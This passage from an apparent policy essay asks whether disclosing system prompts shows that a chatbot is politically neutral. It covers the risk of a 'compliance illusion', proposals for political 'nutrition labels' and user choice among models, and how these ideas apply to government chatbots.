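Companies could publish the instructions they give their models and let the public judge them. According to Fortune, Claude's system prompt includes guidance to avoid persuasive rhetoric and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes if it can describe a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. Readers can debate whether this is a good aim, but they can't tell from the prompt whether Claude achieves it.

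*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory evidence about how well the instructions work. Models can stop following instructions in long conversations, follow some rules more reliably than others, and behave differently after small changes in wording. Executive Order 14319 lets sellers show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, but the White House guidance doesn't explain how agencies should test whether a prompt works. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which an agency approves well-written instructions but learns little about how the model behaves. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers is somewhat better because it gives the model's evaluators the system prompt.

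Reading the prompt is still worthwhile, as Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump showed. But a prompt that isn't slanted is weak evidence of neutrality, since a company can train a slant into the model or change the prompt the day after an inspection. If officials treat disclosure as proof of neutrality and are wrong, they falsely reassure the public, while the company suffers little from the mistake.

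### A choice of models

If companies offered models with different leanings and each user picked one, there would be no need for an official definition of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that describes a model's lean on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries and languages. Maxim Lott's simple monitoring site, Tracking AI, gives chatbots the Political Compass quiz every day, though its results have the usual weaknesses of such quizzes.

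Tech Policy Press criticized a Dutch regulator that had warned about chatbots' voting advice. It asked why a chatbot should have to be more neutral than the partisan newspapers Europeans already read, and argued that regulators should instead promote a variety of models for users to choose from. But a chatbot's political lean is harder to see than a newspaper's, which readers usually know.

Labels could solve that only if they were accurate, and Arya's conservative label was a poor guide to its answers in the Washington Post's test. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever test gave them the most attractive label. Even an accurate label doesn't protect users from influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway people who know about the bias.

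Stray and colleagues object more broadly that opposing groups who each trust only their own chatbot would find it harder to settle anything, so society needs at least some models that both sides trust. But a user who picks the wrong model can switch, while a mistaken official standard could affect every model at once. User choice doesn't help much with government chatbots, however, because someone who asks an agency about their benefits has to use whichever model the agency bought.
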